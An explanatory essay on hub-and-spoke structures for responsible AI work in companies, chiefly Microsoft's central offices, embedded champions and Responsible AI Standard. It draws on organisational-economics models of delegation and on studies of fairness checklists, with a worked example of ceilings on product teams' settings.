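# Hub-and-spoke structures for AI safety and ethics work in companies

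## What a hub-and-spoke structure is

Responsible AI is the industry's name for work meant to keep AI systems safe, fair, transparent and accountable. A company with many AI products can give this work to one central team, leave it to the people who build each product, or divide it between them. A hub-and-spoke structure divides the work. The hub is the central team, which sets company-wide rules and supplies shared tools, advice and review. A spoke consists of one or more embedded representatives, who do responsible AI work from inside a product group.

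Some of these representatives are champions, who do the work on top of another full-time job. Others are embedded specialists, whose whole job is responsible AI. A company can have both. In May 2023 Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* that nearly 350 people at the company worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Her count combines hub staff with people in product groups, so it doesn't show how large each group was. "Product group" is a loose term, because Microsoft also has champions in sales teams. Four of its managers, O'Brien, Sweetman and colleagues, explained in *How global tech companies can champion ethical AI* (2020) that these champions advise on what customers want to do with AI.

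The work runs through a product's whole life, as Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* shows. In a company this large, the "central team" is really several teams. Central staff maintain the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook, and train employees to use it. Product teams assess their own systems against the Standard and build in mitigations, which are changes that reduce harm, such as filters or limits on use. Central teams also test more capable or riskier systems. One of them, the AI Red Team, attacks systems on purpose to find their failures, and it carried out more than 100 of these operations in 2025. Between July 2025 and June 2026, experts from the governance teams and the wider responsible AI community reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The work continues after release with incident response. The risks in scope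 include security holes, privacy breaches, malfunctions and psychological harm to users.

### Neighbouring forms

Four other arrangements look similar to a hub-and-spoke structure but differ in who writes the common rules and who is responsible for applying them inside product groups.

| Form | Company-wide rules | Work inside product groups |
|---|---|---|
| Single central team | The team writes them | Central staff review products from outside |
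| Fully embedded staff, no centre | None; each group writes its own | Specialists do all of it |
| Advisory committee | The committee recommends, others decide | None of its own |
| Centre of excellence | Mostly about tools and how to adopt them | Representatives find uses for AI and coach colleagues |
| Hub-and-spoke | The hub writes them | Embedded representatives with agreed duties apply them |

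Microsoft's training unit for customers, *Design a system for AI governance*, divides the options differently, into a chief ethics officer, an ethics office and an ethics committee. A chief ethics officer can set policy quickly and answers for each decision, but may struggle to get anything implemented without staff. An ethics office has dedicated people at all levels of the company. A committee brings in senior leaders and outside experts who mostly have other jobs. Microsoft recommends combining them, which is reasonable, but these categories don't show where in the company the people work. An ethics office with staff at every level could be a hub with spokes, or it could be one large central team whose members attend other teams' meetings.

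An advisory committee is easy to confuse with a hub because both are central and have expertise, but a committee on its own has nobody to carry its advice into a product and no power to make anyone take it. Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Microsoft's Aether Committee in 2016 to make recommendations on policies, processes and best practices, according to the *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website. The committee could not create or enforce policy, and ITPro reported in *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* that this limit soon became clear. Microsoft then created the Office of Responsible AI to write and enforce the rules, while Aether continued to advise. (ITPro dates the office to 2018; Microsoft and Horvitz both date it to 2019.) A committee can therefore be a useful part of a hub-and-spoke structure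 alongside a hub that has the power to enforce policy.

A centre of excellence is harder to distinguish because it can have the same shape, but its purpose is to spread the use of AI. Microsoft's *Guiding hands* describes how Microsoft Digital, the company's internal IT organisation, separates the two functions. Its AI Center of Excellence works on strategy, architecture, project plans and culture, while a separate team of responsible AI champions reviews the projects. The Center of Excellence also works from the company's responsible AI principles, but the two jobs have competing aims. Microsoft Digital judges its AI initiatives on six dimensions, including revenue, productivity and cost savings. Security and risk management together make up one of the six.

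The software company GitLab mixes governance with AI adoption more thoroughly. Its *Hub & Spoke & Hub* sets out a model for "scaling AI across every function", with a central team called Enterprise AI, a senior "AI Transformation Owner" inside each function, and champions who give 5 to 10% of their time. The central team chooses the platform and is accountable for security, data and governance review. The owner in each function decides which problems to solve with AI and is responsible for improving the function's business metrics. The owner also checks whether tools built inside the function meet central standards, but most of the job is to get AI used. By the definition above, GitLab runs a centre of excellence with governance attached, and a company that copied the structure would need to recognise this before describing it as responsible AI.

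### Two hard cases

Suppose a company has a capable central team, and volunteers in its product groups who care about AI safety and ethics. The volunteers aren't paid for this work and have no agreed duties. Is this a hub-and-spoke structure?

A hub-and-spoke structure needs people outside the central team who have assigned duties, not just volunteers who support the team's work. Without such duties, if a volunteer is busy the week before a launch, the product can go out without any of the volunteers having looked at it, and no one has failed to do their job. Pay is not the deciding factor, since champions at Microsoft also serve on top of their full-time jobs.

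At Microsoft, volunteer groups became spokes when the company gave them a task it expected them to perform. Employees in Microsoft Digital and other business groups had formed these groups around responsible AI. The Office of Responsible AI then decided that every AI initiative should have an impact assessment, a review of whether a project is properly conceived, scoped and secured. Somebody had to guide and review the assessments, and according to Microsoft, the volunteer groups became official teams of champions who did so. Many of the same people probably stayed on.

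The opposite case is a company with full-time specialists in every product group who share only a mailing list. It may well do better work on any single product than the first company, but it has no hub. Two groups can reach opposite conclusions about the same harm, and nobody has the job of settling the disagreement. Groups may also quietly rebuild what another group has already built, which GitLab names as the largest risk in a federated model. GitLab was discussing AI tools, but the same risk applies to safety tests and filters.

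A hub can be one person. If the specialists on the list agreed on common rules, gave one of them the standing job of maintaining those rules, and accepted that person's rulings, that person would be the hub. The definition requires only that people in both the hub and the spokes have standing responsibility, and that there is some way for the hub to pass rules to the spokes and for the spokes to refer difficult cases back. A company can meet it even if its champions have no time for the work and nobody listens to its central team.

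### Microsoft's chart

Microsoft is the clearest example because it uses the term for itself. On an undated training page, Microsoft describes its governance as a hub-and-spoke model that combines centralised and decentralised approaches. Three bodies make up the centre:

- The Senior Leadership Team sets the company's AI principles and has the final word on the most sensitive and novel cases.
- The Office of Responsible AI writes the company-wide rules, prepares employees and customers to follow them, reviews sensitive uses, and works on public policy.
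- The Aether Committee advises both, through six working groups on particular subjects.

The Responsible AI Champs work in the engineering and field teams, whose leaders nominate them. Some engineering groups have also formed whole teams to help them follow the rules.

This older chart shows a few central bodies and many champions, but no senior person in each business who is accountable for the result. By May 2023 Microsoft had added such leaders. Crampton described senior leaders in charge of responsible AI in each core business group, and a Responsible AI Council, which Smith chaired with the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Representatives of Aether and the Office of Responsible AI sat on the council alongside the business leaders accountable for implementation. A later account, Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, adds that each division has a corporate vice president and a division lead,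 and that each organisation within the division has one or more lead champions who direct the other champions. In Microsoft Digital, this structure covers more than 80 AI projects.

Most of this is still in place in 2026. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes quarterly oversight meetings with the council, which is still under Smith and Scott. The council's members are corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business. Division-level leaders carry out policy changes, and champions across the product groups help with daily implementation. Responsible AI leaders also meet regularly with a committee of the board of directors. The Office of Responsible AI remains active and in 2025 started a programme to examine new AI capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover.

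The Aether committee may still meet, or the council may have absorbed its role. The 2026 description of the people and bodies running the programme leaves Aether out. That is weak evidence that the committee has gone, because the same passage also omits the Office of Responsible AI, which still exists and appears elsewhere in the report. In another undated training unit, Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, difficult cases still go to Aether, which advises the Senior Leadership Team. The familiar chart with Aether near the top may therefore be out of date.

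The reporting lines are also less certain than the groups they connect. Crampton wrote in 2023 that she reported to Smith, while Microsoft later described her office as reporting into the board. Both can be true if Smith manages the office and the board receives its reports, but the company hasn't explained the arrangement.

### Where the design came from

Crampton wrote that Microsoft had concluded that a single team or discipline would not be enough, so it "took a page out of our playbooks for privacy, security, and accessibility" when it adopted this structure for AI.

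Microsoft began with security. In 2002 Bill Gates sent employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", and the changes that followed became the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security practices within the company's software development process. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, later prompted a push on privacy, and Microsoft chose to apply the law to customers worldwide. O'Brien and colleagues name these security and privacy efforts as the main models for responsible AI. Microsoft also had champions for security, open source and even competitors' products long before its AI programme.

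The accessibility programme is the closest match. In 2016 Microsoft set up a central accessibility team and placed technical leaders in its engineering groups. Jenny Lay-Flurrie, who became chief accessibility officer at the time, calls this a hub and spoke model in *A Decade of Building for Everyone*, which Microsoft posted in January 2026. The central team defined standards, policy and engineering requirements, and it coached and verified, while dedicated leaders in the product groups were responsible for execution. She describes the partnership as sometimes tense. She gives the company's growth over the period, from about 114,000 to about 228,000 employees, as one reason for the design. Because she ran the programme and is writing in retrospect, her account is better evidence of how the parts fitted together than of how well they worked.

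Accessibility staff could work from international standards, such as the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines that Microsoft uses as a starting point, and privacy staff had a law, but the first people to run AI ethics programmes had neither. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in January 2020, they belonged to a World Economic Forum group of "ethics executives" from 40 companies, most of them in newly created roles or offices. Leaders in the group said their companies lacked even a basic framework, and many were making one-off decisions in reaction to events.

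In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied people in these new jobs and called them "ethics owners". In corporate speech, owning a project means overseeing its integration across the organisation without being solely responsible for it. This is close to what a hub does before it has any spokes. The researchers combined fieldwork with interviews of 17 people from established companies, each with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or sizeable office in California. Fifteen were team leaders or principals with some responsibility for ethics in their job title, and the other two were outspoken employees without supervisory roles.

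The interviewees struggled to say how their companies defined ethics or where it belonged. It could plausibly belong to legal, policy, research, product design, content moderation or corporate social responsibility. It was also unclear whether an ethics owner should report to an inward-facing executive, such as the chief technical officer, or to someone like the chief legal counsel. Ethics owners repeatedly said it was hard to get any measure of ethics into annual personnel reviews, where revenue, launches and user engagement already counted.

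Metcalf and colleagues expected trouble because ethics owners were filling the gap with checklists, training and software packages, chosen because engineers were used to them. They accepted that this helped to get engineers involved, but objected that a completed checklist can give the impression that ethics "has been done" while the business habits that caused the problem carry on. Companies were also copying one another's responses to public scandals, which could spread the same blind spots across the industry. Seventeen interviews at large Californian firms can't show how common any of this was. But the risk also applies to an organisation chart, because companies can copy one about as easily as a checklist.

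A senior leader in a research division also described in the interviews the difficulty an ethics owner faced in a product group. Without regulation, the leader said, any process had to add value and avoid becoming a roadblock, or "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to".

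## The argument for dividing the work

A company can stop people from ignoring a central process by giving all the safety and ethics work to the product groups. Then no outsider obstructs them, but the people who want to launch a product also decide whether it is safe to launch.

The argument for a hub-and-spoke structure is that a central team should set limits and product groups should choose within them. People who know AI safety and ethics well are scarce, and the tests and filters they build can serve many products, so a company should concentrate these people in one team. Some rules also have to be the same everywhere, and product groups want to ship, so they can't be left to decide everything themselves. But they know their users better than a central team does, so a central team that decides every detail will get some wrong.

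Most specialists seem to accept this conclusion. For *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 12 experts whether one specific function should manage responsible AI (RAI) work, and half agreed or strongly agreed. The magazine counts 11 of the 12 as favouring a mix of central and local management. That count may be too high, because the magazine's chart gives the same figure, 92%, as the share who mentioned central management at all.

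A mix of central and local work is also easy to agree with. David Hardoon of Aboitiz Data Innovation strongly agreed with centralising governance, yet wanted each function to put it into practice itself. Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership strongly disagreed, arguing that a single circuit of control suits complex projects badly and leaves out people along the development chain. Opinions like these don't show which work belongs in the centre and which in the product groups. No direct comparisons of the structures exist either, so much of the argument rests on economic theory about when a boss should let a better-informed subordinate decide.

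### Scarce experts and reusable tools

There is little evidence that people who work on AI safety are scarce. *aiSTROM* (Herremans, 2021), a guide for managers planning AI projects, treats AI talent as scarce enough to affect how a company puts its teams together. But the guide is five years old and covers people who build AI rather than people who make it safe. It also leaves open whether an AI team should work across departments or form its own division.

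Reuse is a better reason for a hub. Suppose a safety test costs *F* to build and *a* to adapt to each product. If *n* product groups each build their own, the company pays *nF*. If a hub builds it once and every group adapts it, the company pays *F* + *na*, which is cheaper whenever *a* is less than *F*(1 − 1/*n*). With ten products, the hub saves money if adapting the test to each one costs less than 90% of building it again. A filter for racist abuse can probably be adapted for much less than that. A test of medical advice might not be, if one product is for nurses and another is for children doing homework.

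Product groups with fully embedded staff can share tools without a hub by posting them where other groups can find them. But when a tool needs fixing, somebody has to do a hub's job and maintain it for everyone.

The right to decide is of little use without time to study the decision, which is a problem for a fully central team whose scarce experts review every product themselves. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows nothing about a proposal will usually approve it, since picking an alternative blind would probably be worse, and this gives the subordinate real authority.

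Overload and urgency both make this more likely. In their model, the sooner a product will be obsolete, the less time the boss spends checking it before approving. They also suggest, without working it out formally, that a subordinate might hold back a proposal the boss would dislike until there is little time left to examine it. Microsoft's nearly 2,500 product and feature reviews in a year come to about ten per working day. A handful of central experts could not study that many in any depth, though the figure doesn't show that anybody rubber-stamps them.

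But some overload can be useful. Aghion and Tirole find that a boss who can't check everything gives subordinates more reason to investigate for themselves, so the best organisation in their model is always somewhat overloaded. For a hub, the practical danger is an unlimited remit. MIT Sloan Management Review warns that a central team responsible for all AI use in the company will become a bottleneck, while one responsible only for recognised AI projects will miss risks elsewhere.

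### Rules that have to match

If one product gives dangerous advice, the whole company's reputation suffers, and the product group bears only part of the harm. Aghion and Tirole observe that firms tend to leave purchasing and manufacturing to their divisions but keep central control of decisions that affect the rest of the firm, such as advertising and bargaining with unions. By the same reasoning, a company should set its rule against dangerous advice centrally.

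It is tempting to conclude that the more rules need to match, the more a company should centralise. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, show that this doesn't follow. In their model there are two divisions, each with a manager who alone knows its local conditions. Write θ₁ for conditions in the first division, and d₁ and d₂ for the two divisions' decisions. The first division's loss is

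(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)².

The first term is the cost of fitting local conditions badly. The second is the cost of coordinating badly with the other division, and δ is how much that matters. Each manager puts weight λ on his own division's profit and 1 − λ on the other's, where λ runs from ½ (he cares about both equally) to 1 (he cares only about his own). Headquarters cares about total profit but has to rely on reports from the managers that nobody can check.

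Managers exaggerate how unusual their divisions are because they expect headquarters to compromise between them. When coordination matters more, headquarters compromises more, and the exaggeration gets worse. If the managers instead decide for themselves after talking to each other, a greater need for coordination makes them listen more and exaggerate less. With λ = 0.6 and δ = 1, a manager would like headquarters to think his conditions are about 13% more extreme than they are, and would like the other manager to think they are 26% more extreme. When δ = 10, the figures are 19% and 21%. Headquarters has then lost most of its advantage in getting honest reports, while each manager still knows his own division first-hand.

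As a result, decentralising works better whenever λ is below 17/28, or about 0.61, however much coordination matters. It also works better at any λ above ½ if coordination matters little. Leaving decisions to headquarters works better only when managers strongly favour their own divisions and coordination is important.

Before 1918, division managers at General Motors received a share of their own division's profits and sometimes worked against the company's interests. The company later set up committees where divisions exchanged ideas, and a bonus plan that also rewarded contributions to the whole corporation's profit, while the divisions stayed largely independent. A company could try the same with responsible AI by paying product leaders partly for the whole company's safety record and having them meet regularly, without a hub that makes rules.

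That is a serious case for fully embedded staff, but it depends on getting the incentives right first. The ethics owners whom Metcalf and colleagues interviewed found it hard to get ethics into personnel reviews that already counted launches and revenue. Product groups also release at different times. Alonso and colleagues find that when one division moves first, its manager does what suits that division, knowing the other will have to adjust. Centralising then works better whenever managers put more weight on their own division's profit than on the other's (λ above ½), once coordination matters enough. In AI, the first group to ship a feature could set the standard for everyone else.

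Some companies also have one product that matters far more than the rest. Deimen (2023), in *Information and Authority in Multi-Divisional Organizations*, finds that when two divisions matter about equally, headquarters should often decide, but when one matters more, it can be better to let that division decide. A company that earns nearly all its money from one chatbot might sensibly let that chatbot's safety team write the rules for the company's minor products.

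Some common rules serve a purpose other than making products match. A ban on helping users make weapons, for example, should apply to every product because the harm is the same everywhere and there are no local conditions to weigh against it. Someone only has to write the ban once and keep it up to date.

### What product groups know

The people who build a drug reference for nurses know what nurses ask and which warnings nurses will find useless. A central team that makes the decision can ask them, but it may not get an accurate answer, because a group that wants looser settings has a reason to describe its users as more expert than they are. Better communication technology doesn't solve this, as Alonso and colleagues point out, because it makes information easier to send without removing the sender's reason to distort it.

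A harder objection is that product groups may not know their users well either, because somebody still has to run the interviews and read the complaints. Aghion and Tirole built their model around this problem. The boss and the subordinate each put in effort to learn which projects are good, and the boss succeeds with probability E. If the boss has formal authority, the subordinate gets his preferred project only when the boss has learned nothing, so his reward for finding out is proportional to 1 − E. If the subordinate has formal authority, the reward is proportional to 1 − βE, where β is the share of the benefit from his own preferred project that he would get from the boss's.

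With E = 0.5 and β = 0.4, a subordinate's reward for investigating is 50% of the full benefit if his boss can overrule him and 80% if the decision is his. Giving him the decision therefore makes him investigate more, but the company loses control when the two disagree.

In the same model, a decision should stay at the centre when the boss already knows the subject well, because the subordinate's extra effort then adds little. Aghion and Tirole expect firms to keep decisions about the things they know best from experience. Central specialists who have spent years dealing with child sexual abuse material probably know more about it than any product group, and I can't see what local discretion would add.

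### What product groups want

The argument assumes only that a product group, given the same facts, would choose a somewhat looser setting than is best for the company as a whole. The group has good reason to want to launch, since a product that never launches helps nobody, and it also suffers if the launch goes badly.

A small difference of this kind can even help. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, study a subordinate who has to spend effort to learn the facts and may fail. Under certain conditions on how burdensome that effort is, the boss does better with a slightly biased subordinate than with an unbiased one. This is because the boss can rule out the choice the subordinate would make in ignorance, which gives the subordinate more reason to investigate. The boss loses less by ruling out that choice when the boss's own favourite is a different one.

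Letting product groups make a decision may work better than keeping it at the centre and asking them for advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared these two arrangements for a boss and a subordinate. He found that handing the decision over completely is better unless the conflict between their interests is large compared with the boss's uncertainty about the facts, because a subordinate who expects the boss to correct for his bias shades his advice. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the boss worse off unless the conflict is extreme, and that it can be best to give the decision to an intermediary.

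This is awkward for hubs because their reviews often work like vetoes. It is more encouraging for embedded specialists if their aims lie between the hub's and the product group's, which depends on their incentives. A limit announced in advance differs from a veto because the product group knows before it starts work which choices the hub will leave alone.

### A worked example

A small model shows how much such a limit can gain. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't measure any real company.

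Suppose every product has a right level of permissiveness, t, between 0 (block as much as possible) and 1 (block as little as possible). All values of t are equally likely. Only the product group knows t, and it prefers the level t + b. If the product launches at level d, the company's loss is (d − t)².

**The centre decides blind.** Its best choice is the middle, ½. The average squared distance from ½ is 1/12, or 0.083, whatever b is.

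When the product group decides, it always picks t + b, so the loss is b². That is 0.010 when b = 0.1 and 0.160 when b = 0.4.

**The centre decides after advice it can't verify.** *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) uses the same preferences and builds on a classic result by Crawford and Sobel. If the centre believed an exact report of t, it would choose t, so the group would want to overstate it. The group can therefore credibly report only a range, and each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it. When b = 0.1, two ranges fit, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. Three don't, because their total width would be more than 1.2. The centre picks the middle of the range it hears, 0.15 or 0.65. At t = 0.3 the group's ideal is 0.4, halfway between these, so the group gains nothing by lying. The expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. When b = 0.4, not even two ranges fit, so the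 advice is worthless and the loss is 0.083 again.

**The product group chooses under a ceiling.** The best ceiling is the level the centre would pick if it knew only that t was high enough for the ceiling to bind. A ceiling c binds when t is above c − b, and the middle of the range from c − b to 1 is (1 + c − b)/2. Setting this equal to c gives c = 1 − b. When the ceiling doesn't bind, which has probability 1 − 2b, the group picks t + b and the loss is b². The cases where it binds add 2b³/3 to the expected loss. The total is b² − 4b³/3, which is 0.009 when b = 0.1 and 0.075 when b = 0.4.

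| Arrangement | Expected loss, b = 0.1 | Expected loss, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre decides blind | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Product group decides | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Centre decides after unverifiable advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Product group chooses under a ceiling of 1 − b | 0.009 | 0.075 |

The ceiling gives the smallest loss in both columns. When b = 0.1, it barely improves on letting the group decide, and a hub that only set the ceiling might not be worth running. When b = 0.4, it barely improves on deciding blind, because the ceiling is 0.6 and the group gets its own choice only when t is below 0.2, or for one product in five. The gain is largest when b is about 0.29, where deciding blind and full delegation both lose 0.083 and the ceiling reduces the loss to 0.051. There is no gain once b reaches 0.5. In the model, dividing the work therefore helps most when the conflict is moderate.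 A fully embedded structure does almost as well when the conflict is small, as does a fully central one when it is large.

The even spread of t also makes the ceiling work better. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that letting the subordinate choose within an interval is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. But if most products need tight settings and very few need loose ones, the centre can do better by ignoring the group and imposing one level (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004). The group's freedom at the low end then does too much harm, because so many products fall there.

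### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes that the ceiling is enforced. If a product group can ignore it, the loss rises to that of full delegation. This hardly matters when b = 0.1, but when b = 0.4 the loss more than doubles, from 0.075 to 0.160, and the company would have done better to let the centre decide without the group's information. An unenforceable limit therefore does the most harm where the conflict is greatest, and enforcement depends on who can actually stop a release.

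The hub also has to keep its promise to let groups choose. Once a group has revealed t by choosing t + b, the hub will be tempted to cut the setting to t. If it does, later groups will stop being candid, and the company will again have to rely on advice it can't verify. Alonso and Matouschek work out when a boss who deals with a long series of subordinates can resist this temptation. In the example, their condition requires the hub to value the next decision at least 31% as much as the current one if b = 0.1, and about 95% as much if b = 0.4. A hub that can't make its promise credible should offer a short menu of fixed settings instead.

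The hub's own aims may also be wrong. Suppose its staff are blamed for incidents but get no credit for useful features, so that their ideal is t − 0.2. With b = 0.1, they would set the ceiling at 0.5 instead of 0.9. The company's expected loss would be 0.046, more than four times its loss with no ceiling. A hub that shares the product groups' wish to ship would see no reason to set a ceiling, and at b = 0.4 the company's expected loss would be 0.160. Some managers also like making decisions. Dessein and Holden (2021) model superiors who enjoy power, and find that they hoard decisions most at the top of the hierarchy.

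A hub also cannot look up b. If it believes b is 0.1 when it is really 0.4, it sets the ceiling at 0.9 and the company loses 0.102, which is worse than deciding blind. If it believes b is 0.4 when it is really 0.1, it sets the ceiling at 0.6 and the company loses 0.027, about three times what it would lose with the right ceiling. Since b probably differs between product groups, a single ceiling for the whole company will be too high for some groups and too low for others.

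Real products have more than one setting, and the hub and the product group often control different ones. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) finds that sharing control of two activities can improve communication when the activities complement each other. When they are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse and is never optimal. If a strict company-wide filter makes a product's own safeguards less necessary, the two may be substitutes, and splitting control of them between the hub and the product group could be a mistake.

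Finally, in the example, the product group already knows t. If the group had to find t out, a tight ceiling would remove most of its reason to try. With b = 0.4 and a ceiling of 0.6, learning t improves the group's own expected result by only 0.003, compared with 0.083 without a ceiling. With b = 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.9, the improvement is still 0.081. Ball and Gao show that when the bias is small enough, the boss should set a ceiling and also rule out choices close to the one the subordinate would make without investigating. A hub could similarly refuse to let a product launch on the default settings until the group has shown that it studied its users.

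## Turning principles into requirements

A ceiling on what product groups may do only works if people can tell when a product has exceeded it. The ceiling in the worked example was a number, but in a company it usually starts as a sentence, such as Microsoft's fairness principle, "AI systems should treat all people equitably". Two reasonable people could disagree about whether a given product does that.

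Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard shows how a company can turn a principle into something a reviewer can check. The company announced a re-engineered Standard at the start of September 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks*). It has described the new version but apparently hasn't published the full text. Rule-by-rule detail is therefore available only for version 2, which Microsoft (2022) released in full.

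### From principle to sign-off

For fairness, version 2 has five steps:

1. The principle is that AI systems should treat people equitably.
2. Three goals say what this means in practice. F1 is similar quality of service for different demographic groups. F2 is small differences between groups when a system allocates resources or opportunities, for example in healthcare, housing or employment. F3 is to minimise outputs that stereotype, demean or erase groups.
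3. Requirements tell the team what to do. Under F1.4, for example, the team must write down the largest performance gap between groups that it will accept, along with any minimum level that every group should get.
4. The evidence is the team's record of its test results before release, including anything that explains the remaining gaps, such as background noise in a speech recognition system.
5. At sign-off, reviewers approve the team's impact assessment, which sets out whom the system could harm and how.

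Microsoft modeled the fairness rules on its work to improve its speech-to-text service, which had performed less well for some groups of speakers. *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022) explains that the Standard records the process the company followed.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) applies the process to an invented product that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. Patients on low incomes may have a history of short stays because they couldn't afford longer ones. A system trained on those records could predict short stays for them even when they are seriously ill, which would make it harder for them to get a bed. The product team considers F1 and F2, and picks F2 because the system allocates healthcare. It plans to test the data and the system for low-income patients, and to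 rethink the design if it finds disparities.

The choice between F1 and F2 matters more than the guide explains. Under F1, the team might check whether predictions are equally accurate for rich and poor patients. They could well be, because the poor patients really did leave early. The system would then pass the test and still do the harm. F2 directs the team to look at who gets the beds, which is closer to the problem. The team would still need to compare patients with similar medical needs, and F2 doesn't mention need.

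The team has to complete the impact assessment early, usually while it is defining the product, and get it approved before development starts. It must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

When signing off on Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), each reviewer confirms that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise within the team". At minimum, the team's product or program manager also checks that the form is complete. Parts of the company can require further approvals. Neither check establishes that the product is fair. A team can miss its own fairness target and still comply with F1, as long as it reassesses the design, documents what accounts for the gap and tells customers about it.

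### What changed in 2026

Version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard grouped 17 goals by principle. Nine applied to every AI system. The other eight, including all three fairness goals, applied only under certain conditions. The product team, which wanted to launch, first judged whether each of these applied by filling in "Yes" or "No". It had to explain a "No" on fairness, and a reviewer could disagree.

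Microsoft now sorts its requirements first by type of technology. One chapter covers AI that the company develops, and a new one covers AI applications that it deploys but other companies develop. The developer chapter has separate categories for models, platform services that others build on, and finished applications. Core requirements apply in each category, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) or conversations in which users might become emotionally attached to a chatbot.

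Microsoft employees releasing generative AI also answer a small set of factual questions, and are then automatically sent the requirements that fit. One question might be whether the product remembers past conversations. That is harder to answer misleadingly than whether some users "might experience differences in quality of service", so the product group has less room to decide which requirements apply to it. But if the questions miss something important about a new product, the team could get the wrong requirements without noticing. Microsoft has added quality checks, which may catch some of these cases.

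The company had been adding to version 2 for years, with requirements for generative AI in 2023 and separate guidance in 2024 and 2025 on subjects such as persistent memory and agents that operate a computer. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes core requirements that always apply and scenario requirements that can change as capabilities and risks do. According to Microsoft's online summary of the changes, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped with the rewrite, and the company reviewed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. Fairness is still one of the six principles, but Microsoft doesn't appear to have published what happened to F1, F2 and F3.

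### What to fix and what to leave open

Some duties should be the same for every product. Under version 2, a system that impersonates a human must be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Users of any product are unlikely to be better off deceived about this. The hub should also fix the definitions that decide when a case needs outside review, because otherwise a product group could avoid review by writing its own. Microsoft does this with its list of sensitive uses, which teams must report to the Office of Responsible AI.

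The choice of demographic groups is a good example of what a requirement should leave open. Version 2 requires teams to identify the groups at risk, including groups defined by a combination of factors, but doesn't name them. Accent may matter most for a speech recogniser and income for the hospital system, and the product group is better able to find this out.

Thresholds are harder. Version 2 lets each team set its own, so in the earlier model's terms, the product group chooses its own ceiling. A team that wants to launch could set a maximum gap between groups that is large enough to meet easily. It can also choose whether to measure the gap in absolute or relative terms. If a speech recogniser gets 4% of words wrong for one group and 6% for another, the absolute gap is two percentage points and the relative gap is 50%. Writing the target down before testing helps a little, since reviewers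 can question it.

But a single company-wide number would often be worse. A maximum gap of two percentage points in word error rates might suit dictation software, could be too loose for emergency calls, and doesn't apply to an image generator. A hub could instead approve each group's number, or publish a default for each type of product and ask for a written reason when a group departs from it.

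F3, another of the Standard's fairness rules, is too vague to check fully. A reviewer can see whether the team made a plan to test for stereotyping and followed it, but not whether the team "minimized" the potential for stereotyping, because the rule sets no target. Microsoft acknowledged in 2022 that methods for reducing these harms were less advanced than those for reducing unequal service or allocation, so a specific target might have implied more precision than the methods could support.

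F1.6 has the opposite problem. When a product falls short, the team must reassess aspects of its design, such as the training data, features, objective function and training algorithm. A team that builds a chatbot on another company's model may control none of these. It could change the system instruction or filter the outputs, but the rule doesn't list either. The 2026 version has separate rules for models and applications, which should make such mismatches less common.

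### The work of fitting a checklist to a product

Whatever the hub leaves open, somebody in the product group has to fill in. Two studies of a fairness checklist show what this involves.

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers developed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They began with 14 interviews, then held two rounds of workshops on a draft. Participants marked which items would be easy or difficult for their teams, suggested changes, and discussed storyboards of how a team might use the checklist. The final version covers six stages, from first imagining a system to changing it after launch.

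Most fairness work at these companies was ad hoc and depended on individuals who cared about it. Participants wanted a checklist to fit the points where their teams already paused, and they expected product managers to tailor it. They thought it would be especially hard to get the views of diverse stakeholders and to monitor fairness after launch. At that stage, teams typically tracked measures such as revenue and speed but not fairness, even when they had tested for it beforehand.

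Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, then studied how people tailor the 2020 checklist to their own work. They interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. Participants described a recent project, adapted the checklist while thinking aloud, and drew how the process would go in their team.

Teams first had to decide which items on the list to keep, change or add. One participant, who worked on health products, added concerns such as patient privacy law, and their team reviewed the list at a half-day kickoff meeting or in a separate session. Another wanted to group the items by theme instead of by the six stages. Participants also wanted to build the list into existing reviews and project software. One suggested attaching it to privacy review to avoid "review fatigue". This would save time but might lead a team to treat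 fairness as part of privacy.

Turning items into tasks was harder. One participant loved an item about whom the system would give power to or take power from, but expected colleagues to reply, "What's something actionable?" Someone then had to assign each task, set a deadline and rank it against the team's other work. Participants mostly saw this as the product manager's responsibility, with help from data scientists, and far fewer mentioned outside experts such as nurses. Participants were often unsure who should decide whether an item was finished. One wanted a trained adviser on the team to decide, a role close to that of an embedded representative.

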